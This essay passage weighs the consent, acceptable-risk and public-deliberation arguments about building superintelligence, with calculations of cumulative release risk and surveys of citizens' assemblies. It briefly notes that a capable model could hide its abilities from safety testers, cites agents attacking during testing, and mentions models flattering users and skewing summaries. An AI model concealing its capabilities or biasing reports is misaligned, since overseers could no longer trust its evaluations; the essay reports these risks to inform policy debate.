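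The second difference is less clear-cut than he suggests, because a successful superintelligence would also be worth far more than five minutes. Someone with 40 years left to live who accepts a 1 percent chance of death to save five minutes gives up about 210,000 minutes of life on average, so we can reject that bargain without a theory of consent.

If instead one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, jumping might be a reasonable risk, and the sick passenger might beg for it. The driver should still ask the others, because their lives are at stake too. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery may rebut Häggström's claim that the bargain is bad, but it doesn't address his complaint that nobody asked the passengers.

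### The Trinity test

A few people have risked everyone's lives before. As the Manhattan Project prepared the first nuclear explosion, some uncertainty remained about whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most of the physicists thought it would not, and three of them studied the problem more closely. They concluded that ignition was very unlikely but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945, although the people in charge did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not ignite.

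Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, said that these risks needed further research, and released the model anyway.

The physicists' report that Häggström cites dates from 1946, so nobody could have read that version before the test. But it is hardly reassuring that the physicists still wanted more work a year after the test.

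The Trinity test is a precedent for taking such a risk without asking, but it doesn't show that anyone had the right to. People are alive to cite it only because the gamble succeeded. The physicists could also use established physics to calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, an advantage AI developers lack. After the first bomb exploded safely, the second was much less of a gamble, but an AI developer's next model is more capable than the last, so its safety is partly an open question again.

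### The Faust parameter

Nobody can demand that others impose no risk at all. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. He would not object to an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation.

If the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a million, the expected death toll is 8,000, which he considers a lot for one product. He does not treat that number as decisive, because he distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He also sees no need to count future generations, because he thinks it is impractical to argue about people a million years from now if AI might kill us and our families by 2030.

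In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI, defined a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent.

Häggström presents the Faust parameter as the extinction risk that Aaronson would accept for continued AI development, partly because AI might protect us from other dangers. Aaronson does express that hope elsewhere in the essay, but he defines the parameter as the highest risk he would accept for knowledge alone, such as knowledge of the origin of the universe or the nature of consciousness. Someone who also wanted cures for diseases might accept a higher risk.

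Aaronson's limit of 2 percent is lower than most prominent researchers' estimates of the risk, though it may sound reckless. Anyone who accepted both his limit and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent would have to oppose building superintelligence. One commenter told Aaronson that his position was inconsistent, because the commenter thought no one could reasonably put the risk below about 30 percent. Häggström says only that his own limit is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double digits.

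Faust parameters also vary from person to person. Aaronson may risk his own life to learn the true theory of quantum gravity, but his neighbours may care less about the answer. The people who build AI may have unusually high ones. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. He also concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

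Selfish people leave future generations out of the calculation, and those in charge may also expect more than a normal share of the benefits. Let ordinary life be worth 1, death 0, and life after a successful launch *V*. Launching is then attractive at any risk below

1 − 1/*V*.

A member of the public who expects advanced AI to make life 1.25 times as good should accept a risk of up to 20 percent. A founder who also expects glory and a fortune, making life three times as good, should accept a risk of up to 67 percent.

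Binder adds that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. In this example, a technique that cut the risk from 80 percent to 50 percent would persuade the founder to launch, although that is still far above the risk the public accepts.

### One release after another

Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. If Altman may take a 2 percent risk with GPT-5, he can presumably do the same with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and so can the developers of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

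If each release has a probability *p* of killing everyone, provided that all the earlier ones went well, the total risk from *n* releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 2 percent each, the total passes one half at the 35th release.

| Risk per release | 5 releases | 10 releases | 35 releases | 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 16% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.5% |

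The formula assumes that the risk from each release is independent of how earlier releases went. Suppose instead that the 2 percent is the chance that current training methods have a fatal flaw, and that the first release would reveal it. If that release went well, the later ones would be safe, so the total risk would stay at 2 percent. Reality is probably somewhere in between. A safe release is some evidence that the methods work, but weaker evidence that they will work for a much more capable model.

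The Faust parameter makes more sense as a limit on the total risk from developing AI. Keeping the total over 35 releases to 2 percent would mean that each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700. Developers would also have to share this limit. If five companies each imposed a 2 percent risk, the public would face a total risk of almost 10 percent, even though no company had exceeded the risk it considered acceptable.

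### Who has to prove what

Häggström thinks developers must convincingly show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom. Their rule works well for activities that mainly affect the people who choose them. But a developer that might endanger everyone is more like a drug company, which has to show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it.

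Häggström argues that current safety tests can't provide this proof. Developers can't test every situation a model will face. A clever enough model could also hide its abilities, so testers would have to trust the model before they could trust the results. Testing can itself be dangerous because it requires running the model, as the attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed.

If nobody can prove that a model is safe, requiring proof amounts to a ban until methods improve. Häggström can accept a ban, since he wants the companies to stop. Someone who wants development to continue under strict rules would have to accept weaker evidence and specify how weak it may be.

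### Why a patient's consent does not transfer

Medicine has the best-developed rules on asking people before endangering them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the requirement of informed consent replaced an older trust in doctors' judgement during the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, declared the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so the first launch would be more like an experiment than like the heart surgery in Bostrom's analogy.

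A doctor can treat one patient and leave the next alone, but a developer can't launch superintelligence only for those who agree. Häggström discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's argument that almost no engineering project affecting many people could go ahead if everyone had a veto. If 99.9 percent of the world's people agreed to a launch, eight million would still refuse. Hansson thinks that if a project can go ahead despite such refusals, we should not call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

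Hansson also objects that the people a project affects often don't form a clearly defined group, so it isn't clear whom to ask. He adds that informed consent usually means accepting or rejecting a finished proposal, while people should also help to develop the alternatives. The first objection is less of a problem with extinction, since it would affect everyone. The second applies fully, because a company that asked the public to approve or reject its launch plan would already have excluded options such as a slower pace or less powerful systems.

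Even a unanimous vote would leave out small children, who can't give informed consent, and people who don't exist yet, who can't consent at all. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that the debate about whether future generations would consent to inherited genetic changes is full of philosophical confusion, and that informed consent gives no reason to restrict such changes. The difficulty is at least as great with extinction, since the people who would have lived will never exist to object. There may be strong reasons to protect the future, but a refusal by future people can't be one of them.

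### Collective consent

Häggström agrees that medical consent is a poor model for decisions of this size, but denies that companies may therefore do as they like. He says they would need *collective consent*, which a population gives through a legitimate procedure. This would require democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition met. He would ask for collective consent even without a risk of extinction, because the companies' plans could transform work and every other part of society.

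*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a statement from late 2025 that tens of thousands of people signed. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, even a system that experts considered safe would need the public's agreement.

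In his later attack on Bostrom, Häggström asked for consent from a solid majority of the world's population, which is much harder to get than a win in an election. Americans make up about 4 percent of humanity, so even a perfect American election would leave out most of the people at risk, many of whom live in countries without free elections.

A majority vote also doesn't let the minority opt out of the risk. We usually accept losing a vote because we can live with the result and try to reverse it later. If a launch went wrong, the people who voted against it could do neither, which is a good reason to require more than a bare majority. Häggström doesn't say how large a solid majority must be. Collective consent is a compromise, but it would still give people far more say than letting a company's executives decide alone.

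Häggström complained that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" in his paper on timing, and took this as a sign of a shockingly elitist attitude. Bostrom does leave consent out, but he told readers he was analysing the consequences of each choice, regardless of who should make it, so the charge of elitism goes too far.

The omission still matters, because Bostrom himself finds that no launch date is best for everyone. In a footnote, he notes that what people say they want may differ from their narrow self-interest, because they misunderstand it, care about their grandchildren or future generations, or hold other beliefs about the risk. Some of these are reasons to inform people before asking what they want. But someone who refuses the risk for a grandchild's sake is not confused, and a calculation of self-interest gives nobody the right to overrule them.

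### The people who die waiting

The most serious reply to Häggström is that delay also kills people who never agreed to it. A patient with a fatal disease might accept a 10 percent risk of extinction for a chance of a cure, and will die if others insist on waiting. On this view, those who want to wait must also justify imposing their choice on those who do not.

About 170,000 people die each day worldwide, so a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, equals little more than an hour of ordinary mortality. If superintelligence would end most deaths, delaying it for years to avoid so small a risk would be hard to justify. At a 10 percent risk, the expected toll is 800 million, or almost thirteen years of deaths from all causes. These figures make the case for haste look stronger than it is, because they ignore how many years of life each person loses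 and assume that a successful launch ends all deaths at once.

Many people also distinguish between causing harm and allowing it. In an online debate about this among readers of Bostrom's paper, one pointed out that we blame a factory whose pollution causes cancer but not a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure. Another replied that someone who holds a surgeon at gunpoint to stop an operation does harm the patient, and that a government that forces AI companies to stop causes harm in the same way.

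Both examples are convincing, but they apply to different actors. A developer that decides to stop is like the scientist and needs nobody's permission. A government that bans AI prevents others from building it, so it owes an explanation to those who might have benefited. Supporters of a ban can't deny that it has victims. *An International Agreement* accepts that its proposed halt would give up some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule.

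The surgeon in the example, however, endangers only the patient. If the operation could also kill everyone else in the hospital, stopping it would protect them. The dying patient can accept the risk for themselves, but not for the others. People who would take the gamble therefore have a claim to be heard in a collective decision, and a strong claim to faster medical research, but they can't authorise a company to endanger those who refuse.

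A careful developer that exposes us to a 10 percent risk could also claim to be rescuing us if a careless rival would otherwise expose us to a 20 percent risk. Rescuers don't always have to ask first, as when someone pulls an unconscious stranger from a burning car. But the public, unlike the stranger, can answer, and developers have had years to ask. Häggström lists "someone else will do it" among the explanations for companies' behaviour, but points out that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. A developer would at least have to show that the rival can't be stopped and that its own haste doesn't make the rival more dangerous.

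### Technologies that nobody voted on

When people ask who gave OpenAI or Google the right to release language models, Aaronson replies that one could ask the same about the earlier entrepreneurs who released the printing press, cars or the Internet. He also asks what right anyone has to take AI away now that people have seen what it can do. Häggström partly agrees, conceding that a veto for everyone would have stopped the progress that made so many people richer.

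Most of those technologies left people some way to avoid them. A town could keep cars out of its centre, and a country could ban a drug that others allowed. When cars killed people, the survivors could sue, demand seat belts and change the law. If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, no town or country could have opted out, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. The history of cars shows that societies can introduce a technology without first getting everyone's consent when they can survive and repair its early failures, but it gives little support for imposing a risk that they might not survive.

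Aaronson's better example is the activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. He argues that they were sure they were saving the world, but made it more dependent on fossil fuels and so worsened climate change. Future generations can't escape that harm either, and never agreed to it. Refusing a technology can therefore impose risks too, and those who want to stop AI should count them. But people can still build reactors after a mistaken refusal, though at great cost and with some damage already done, and they could still build superintelligence after an unnecessary delay.

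Compensating people might make up for giving them no way to avoid the risk, since workers accept dangerous jobs for higher pay. Developers would have to pay everyone in advance, because later payments would do nothing for those who die. On Jones's figures, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an American. Paying that to eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. The figure would be lower in poorer countries, but the total would still be far more than any company could pay.

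A developer might reply that the benefits of superintelligence would compensate people for the risk. Some people would accept that bargain, especially if they had a legal right to a share of the gains. A developer's hopes for abundance don't give them that right. Others would not accept a one-in-ten chance of losing their children for any amount of wealth. A developer cannot tell from a risk estimate how many people would refuse, or what would change their minds.

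## Whether the decision needs broad public deliberation

How many people say they would refuse depends on how they are asked. A poll records people's current opinions, usually formed without much reflection. A vote settles a matter whether or not the voters have discussed it. When a company consults the public, it chooses the question and the participants, and decides what to do with the answers.

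*Public deliberation* is informed discussion among ordinary citizens, meant to shape a decision. Organisers of a citizens' assembly typically choose people by lottery, have experts with different views brief them, and give them time to argue before they make recommendations. A deliberative poll also asks participants the same questions before and after the discussion to measure how far their views change. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, say that assemblies usually have 50 to 200 people and that even well-funded deliberative polls rarely go beyond a few hundred.

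### Legitimacy, knowledge and durability

People who want the public to deliberate about superintelligence may mean that this would make the decision legitimate, better informed, or lasting. Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a wise decision can come from a panel nobody has heard of, and a fair process doesn't guarantee one.

The argument from legitimacy starts from the claim, discussed in the previous section, that people exposed to a grave risk should have a say in it. Deliberation adds some assurance that they know what they are agreeing to. But a hundred people chosen by lottery can't consent on behalf of everyone else. Their recommendation needs authority from another source, such as a referendum or a parliament that has promised to vote on it. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that citizens are more willing to accept decisions they dislike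 when they think the process was fair and inclusive. This is good evidence about acceptance, but it doesn't establish legitimacy, since people have accepted many decisions that nobody had the right to make.

The claim about knowledge is more surprising, since most citizens know little about AI. It relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of individually abler people who all think alike. Averaging is the simplest example. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three specialists who trained together guess 16, 18 and 20. Their average error is 8, and the average of their guesses, 18, is also off by 8. Three outsiders guess 1, 5 and 27. Their average error is more than 10, but the average of their guesses is 11, which is off by only 1.

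This works only because the outsiders' errors point in different directions. If they had all read the same alarming or reassuring article, their errors would add up instead. Discussion can also make people's errors more alike, and nobody can check the answer after an extinction. The result is a reason to include different kinds of people in the study of AI risk, but it doesn't show that an assembly would estimate the probability of catastrophe better than researchers do.

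Public deliberation is better suited to informing the other part of the decision, which is what people want and what they would risk to get it. Researchers have no special knowledge of either. Enríquez and colleagues also report that participants learn a good deal about policy and revise their views in response to evidence.

Lasting public support matters more for restricting superintelligence than for launching it. A government that halts development has to maintain the halt through changes of leadership, perhaps for decades, which will be hard if voters never understood the reason for it. A launch needs public support for only one day, so someone who wants to launch could rely on a brief surge of enthusiasm.

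### Who has defined the risk

*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, makes the best-known argument for giving ordinary people more control over existential risk. Cremer and Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study such risks, object that a small, unusual group has defined both the danger and its remedies.

Cremer and Kemp call this group's outlook the *techno-utopian approach*. It combines the hope that people will turn into something better than human, the view that a larger number of happy lives is always better, and the belief that the far future matters most. Under one influential definition from this tradition, it is an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches the highest feasible level of technology. A billion years of sustainable and fairly shared life without major technical progress would belong in the same category as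 extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect most people would find this bizarre.

Cremer and Kemp offer only suggestive evidence that the outlook is rare. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were men. Neither survey asked the general public about existential risk. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they think it is dangerous for governments to rely on one when philosophers disagree and the facts are uncertain.

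The outlook affects which remedies people consider. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord named AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, and recommended research into making advanced AI safe. Cremer and Kemp ask why he didn't recommend delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. They note that the same field is more willing to ban dangerous experiments in biology, and suggest that it treats AI more gently because the techno-utopian future depends on AI.

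In "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp want proposals for reducing existential risk to go through deliberative assemblies and then wait for the approval of a wider body of citizens. They also see democracy as a safeguard, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a policy that could kill a large part of the electorate, whereas a theorist might sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a vast future. They cite surveys in which the public shows little enthusiasm for using nuclear weapons and strong support for preventing climate disaster.

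The public may be good at stopping reckless schemes and still sometimes stop things that should go ahead. Cremer and Kemp mention the common complaint that citizens are too afraid of nuclear power. That fear did harm if Aaronson is right that opposition to nuclear power worsened climate change.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a 2000 paper about physics experiments, mainly objects that the acceptable risk of catastrophe depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory chose to consult. Those standards might differ from the public's and even from those of risk specialists. One can share this objection without objecting to utilitarians. Much the same problem arises when an AI company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, and the company also has a financial interest in the decision.

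### The replies

Cremer (2021) announced the paper in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the research she was criticising. She wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication because they feared offending donors. Several funders replied publicly that such criticism would not count against anyone.

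The most substantial reply was that the paper skipped its opponents' best arguments. One reader wanted a proper discussion of *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had written that it was unclear why this would be easier than banning the dangerous ones. They answered the reader that the strategy had hardly any peer-reviewed support, and that nobody held the field's more orthodox papers to such a high standard. Their complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't answer the reader's objection.

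The same reader pointed out that the paper never mentions how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process, which is a serious gap. Bostrom's models show that people who count only their own lives could rationally accept a high risk of extinction, and an assembly of such people might vote for it. But experts don't belong to future generations either, and they may have more to gain from an early launch. Organisers can ask some members of an assembly to argue for people not yet born, which at least gets the arguments heard.

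Another commenter could not see how anyone could both want to stop a technology and distrust global governance, since rival powers would be very unlikely to stop without it. An agreement between states, backed by inspections, might be enough, and it would fall well short of a world government. But the commenter is right that a citizens' assembly in one country can't halt a technology by itself.

Others accused Cremer and Kemp of misrepresenting Bostrom, who had discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to survive if new technology made the destruction of civilisation very likely. He did not claim that the world is in that situation, and he described the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer and Kemp replied in the discussion of Cremer's post that his intentions mattered less than how people would read him, because he had published the idea in a policy journal with a box of policy implications.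 The critics are right about what Bostrom claimed, but Cremer and Kemp are right that an official looking for an excuse could ignore his qualifications. That is one reason for the public to examine such proposals before a government adopts them.

Part of their criticism is now dated. In 2021 they could say that the field rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies, but MIRI, which is among the groups most worried about extinction, now proposes an international halt to the development of superintelligence. This weakens the charge that people who worry about existential risk are bound to favour building AI. However, the same small circle still proposes most of the options.

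### What extinction crowds out

Whoever sets the agenda for a deliberation can decide much of the result. In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, most of them bioethicists, argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now and from the question of who will share in its benefits. They don't dismiss existential risk, but they want people to consider it alongside other urgent problems, including other threats to humanity such as drug-resistant infections.

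Jecker and colleagues are particularly concerned about who leads the discussion. Companies that profit from AI have a conflict of interest when they offer ethical guidance about it, and the paper cites a finding that authors with ties to industry have been publishing far more on AI ethics than academics have. A 2019 review found 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, with more than a third from the United States and Britain and none from Africa or South America. Jecker and colleagues add that a philosophy based on measuring the total good may seem strange in societies where moral thinking begins with duties to family and community.

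It is hard to establish whether attention to extinction takes attention from other problems. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how the dispute intensified in March 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Researchers who study discrimination and other present harms objected that the letter put speculative dangers first. People worried about extinction reply that fixing only the present harms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The two sides also disagree about whether they are competing for the same money. Bristow and colleagues point out that both distrust the companies, worry about competitive pressure and support many of the same regulations.

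A citizens' assembly should let its members widen the question. If organisers ask only what risk of extinction would be acceptable in return for a cure for ageing, they assume that the cure would reach everyone and that superintelligence is the way to get it. Members who care most about losing their jobs, or about who will own the machines, have no way to say so. A broader agenda will take longer and may produce a less precise answer, but it would not confine members to a question that the organisers chose for their own reasons.

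### The Statement on Superintelligence

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only when there was both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". People chose whether to sign the statement, so the number of signatories is not itself a measure of public opinion.

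There is no agreed way to measure either condition. Surveying researchers is one possible measure, and the latest AI Impacts survey clearly shows no consensus that superintelligence would be safe. But even if nine in ten researchers someday put the risk below 1 percent, whether that counts as "safely" would depend on how much risk is tolerable, which is a moral question that agreement among researchers can't settle. A government would have to set a limit first and then judge whether the evidence showed that the risk was below it. It would also have to decide whose opinion counts, since the people who know most about a new system will usually work for the company that built it.

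Public buy-in is harder still. A poll might find a majority in favour if the question mentions cures for cancer and a majority against if it mentions extinction. An assembly avoids some of this, because members have time to consider the question from several sides, but it is too small to measure opinion precisely. If half the population supports a proposal, a random sample of *n* people will usually come within about

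1/√*n*

of the true share. That is 3 percentage points for a poll of 1,000 people, 10 points for an assembly of 100, and 13 for one of 60. A vote of 35 to 25 in an assembly of 60 is therefore compatible with an evenly divided country.

A sensible test would use both methods. An assembly could work out which options and arguments matter, and then a referendum, or large polls in many countries, could measure support for its conclusions. The organisers would have to set the required majority in advance, since a government eager to launch could otherwise call any majority strong. They might also require the majority to last for a year or two, to guard against a launch based on short-lived enthusiasm.

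Under the Statement, the prohibition also continues if scientists can't agree or the public never forms a view. This puts the burden of persuasion on those who want to build superintelligence, as Häggström would like, but people whom superintelligence might have saved would bear the consequences of everyone else's indecision. Someone must also declare that the conditions have been met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would give power to an executive council with initially only two members, the United States and China. A small council could respond quickly, but most of the public whose support the Statement requires would not be represented on it.

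### What happens when people are asked

Polls suggest that many people would accept something like the Statement. The Future of Life Institute released the Statement with a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast development with little regulation. But an organisation campaigning for a ban paid for the survey, and few people will say that they favour building something before it is safe. A poll that asked what people would give up for the extra safety would be more informative.

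In April 2025 the Pew Research Center, which takes no position on AI policy, published surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Fifty-six percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. This gap supports Cremer and Kemp's suspicion that specialists' hopes are unusual. The surveys don't show which group is right, and they measured opinion before any deliberation.

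In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with ways for the public to govern technology, tried to go beyond polling. Working with OpenAI, it asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, what they most wanted AI developers to guard against. Participants repeatedly chose between pairs of statements and could add their own. One of their main concerns was that people would rely too much on systems they didn't understand. The exercise ranked participants' worries but gave them little chance to discuss those worries with one another.

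The same organisation then worked with Anthropic on *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot using Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote and shows where the groups agree. Only about half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version and later added one of the project's principles, about respect for disabled people, to the rules for Claude. The project therefore changed a real product, but it covered how a chatbot should behave, not whether anyone should build a more powerful one.

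Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberation on chatbots in October 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After small-group discussions, most participants were willing to let chatbots imitate people and remember past conversations if users were told. Meta chose the subject and did not ask participants whether the company should slow its development of AI.

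Governments have done less to consult the public. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens for three weekends to discuss Europe's future with AI. But European negotiators had reached political agreement on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to shape the most important law on its subject.

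None of these exercises is known to have changed a decision about whether to build superintelligence or how fast. Deliberation can be more effective when a government connects it to a decision beforehand. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members and a chair, recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion. Parliament then put the question to a referendum, and two thirds of voters agreed. The assembly succeeded partly because the ban was in the constitution, which only a referendum could change, so politicians had a use for its advice. An AI assembly whose report goes to a company's policy team is not connected to a decision in this way.

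### Time, difficulty and fatigue

The most common objection to broad public deliberation is that AI moves too fast for it. Deliberation is slow, and Enríquez and colleagues warn that people can't weigh unfamiliar views in a hurry. *An International Agreement* estimates that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so three months of deliberation during such a pause would use up about half of the lead.

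But developers would not have to stop while citizens deliberated. Nobody has a superintelligence ready to launch, so an assembly can discuss now what conditions a future launch should meet. If something unexpected happened, a standing panel that already knew the subject could reconsider those conditions within weeks. Delay is a much stronger objection to asking the public to approve every new model, which would be impractical.

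The subject is also technical. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (Lahlou, 2025) argues that the volume and complexity of information already overwhelm citizens, which makes societies worse at dealing with long-term dangers. The paper offers no new measurements, but the mechanism is plausible and will be familiar to anyone who has tried to follow the debate about AI risk. Citizens would also have to choose between experts whose risk estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

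Officials have the same difficulty. Lahlou notes that rules requiring people to oversee algorithms fail when those people can't keep up with the systems, so leaving the matter to a ministry doesn't solve the problem. Much of what an assembly would have to decide is not technical. Its members can usefully say whether they would accept a 5 percent risk of extinction for a likely cure for their parents' illnesses, or how much longer they would wait to bring that risk down to 1 percent. Experts can then work out what those answers imply under different estimates. It would be a mistake to ask members for the probability of extinction itself, because such answers change easily with the wording of the question.

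How tiring public deliberation is depends partly on its design. If everybody had to study AI, most would soon give up, and those who stayed would be unrepresentative. Enríquez and colleagues observe that public hearings already favour people with spare time and confidence. Choosing a few hundred people by lottery and paying them spreads the work more fairly. But it doesn't involve the millions who were not chosen, and a decision they have never followed may not last. Broadcasting the sessions and holding a vote at the end would help somewhat, though some people will still ignore the process.

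### One country deciding, and rivals who don't ask

A national assembly, like a national election, leaves out most of the people whom a launch would endanger, so it can't accept that risk on their behalf. It has a better claim to decide on restraint. A country that limits its own developers doesn't expose foreigners to the systems it chooses not to build, although it may delay benefits they wanted or let worse developers take the lead. National deliberation could therefore do much to justify a slowdown, but a launch would need support from many countries. Organisers could draw participants from around the world by lottery, though some governments would prevent their citizens from speaking freely. Even then, the assembly would be more representative than the staff of a few companies in San Francisco.

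Some of those governments may also be building advanced AI. The worry that a dictatorship will keep building while democracies debate assumes that development must pause during deliberation and that citizens will choose to stop. An assembly could hear the evidence about China's progress and decide that its country should keep ahead. It could also help judge how much worse a rival's safe victory would be than one's own, which earlier calculations left open. Intelligence agencies may know what the rival is doing, but they have no special authority on how bad its victory would be for everybody else.

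Public support could make an agreement easier to reach. A rival has more reason to trust a promise to slow down if voters understand it and would punish their government for breaking it. A dictatorship can't offer the same assurance, and inspections would still be necessary. A government also couldn't disclose everything it knew about a rival to an assembly. Members could receive a summary that an independent body had checked, but they would have to take some of it on trust.

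### Persuasion by AI

The newest objection is that AI may soon be able to produce whatever public opinion its owners want. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A company that wanted "strong public buy-in" might be able to manufacture it, and so might a campaign for a ban or a foreign government that wanted its rival to stop.

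This argument is stronger against relying on polls and snap referendums than against deliberation. In an assembly, opponents can answer a misleading claim in front of the people who heard it, and organisers control what members read during the sessions, though not what they read on their phones at night. But if AI can out-argue champion debaters, hearing both sides may not protect people when only one side has a better AI. Organisers could give both sides the same tools or exclude AI from the sessions.

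Keeping language models out of public deliberation would sacrifice some advantages. Enríquez and colleagues think that these models could let many thousands of people deliberate at once. A model could prompt participants to reflect before they post, summarise and group their arguments, and keep the discussion civil. It could also translate between languages, which a global assembly would badly need. Each additional participant would cost little, since the model would do work that now requires trained staff.

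The dangers are also considerable. Enríquez and colleagues note that models tend to flatter their users, lean towards Western values and under-represent minority opinions when they summarise. The last of these would be especially damaging here, because the minority may be the people who refuse to accept the risk whatever the benefits. A one-page summary of ten thousand comments that left out their objections would wrongly suggest a consensus.

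Enríquez and colleagues would therefore use AI to help people reason but keep it away from formal decisions. That is not quite enough for a deliberation about superintelligence, because the companies with the best models have a stake in the answer, and a misaligned model might too. At a minimum, the organisers should run the comments through models from competing developers, have human readers search for objections that all the models missed, and publish every comment so that people can check the summaries. Competing developers might still share an interest in being allowed to continue, so the members should hold their final debate and vote without using AI from any of them.

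## Whether control by fewer developers makes catastrophe less likely

If citizens deliberated about superintelligence, they would have to consider how many organisations should build it. Many people who fear extinction want very few developers, because they think each additional one is another chance for a fatal mistake. Their critics reply that a lone developer could make the same mistake and nobody outside would be able to notice it. A small group might also abuse its control, but the two sides would disagree even if everyone involved meant well.

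### What would be concentrated

People who argue about concentrated control often mean different things by it. A government could concentrate *development* by letting only one organisation train the most capable models. It could concentrate *access* by letting several companies build such models but only approved customers use their dangerous features. It could concentrate the *power to forbid* by giving a regulator or treaty body a veto over new training. The *benefits* of AI, such as profits and new medicines, could also go to a few people or to everyone.

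Concentrating control of AI doesn't require concentrating its benefits, so someone can want a single developer and still want everyone to share what it produces. Few companies build nuclear reactors, few people may handle the fuel, and a regulator can shut down any plant, but almost anyone can buy the electricity. Concentrating the benefits doesn't improve safety and probably reduces it, since teams in the racing model cut more corners when they have more to lose from a rival's victory.

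### Ten developers or one

Suppose that ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of releasing a system that kills everyone. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40%.

With three developers it is 14 percent, and with one it is 5 percent. This is the simplest argument for fewer hands.

The calculation probably overstates the difference because, as with successive releases, the risks may not be independent. Developers use similar training methods, so their systems may share the same flaws. The calculation also assumes that nobody can prevent the later releases. If the first successful superintelligence could protect people from the rest, the risk would depend mainly on how careful the first developer was.

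The risk of catastrophe depends on the number of dangerous launches rather than the number of companies, because the risks add up across launches even if one developer makes them all. Merging ten companies helps only if the new organisation launches fewer dangerous systems than the ten would have, or launches them more carefully.

A merger may also leave some developers out. If eight of the ten developers are Western and merge, three developers remain and the risk falls from 40 to 14 percent. But suppose the merger alarms the two foreign developers, and they hurry so much that each has a 20 percent chance of a fatal release. The total risk is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.80², or 39 percent, which is almost as high as before the merger.

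### The unilateralist's curse

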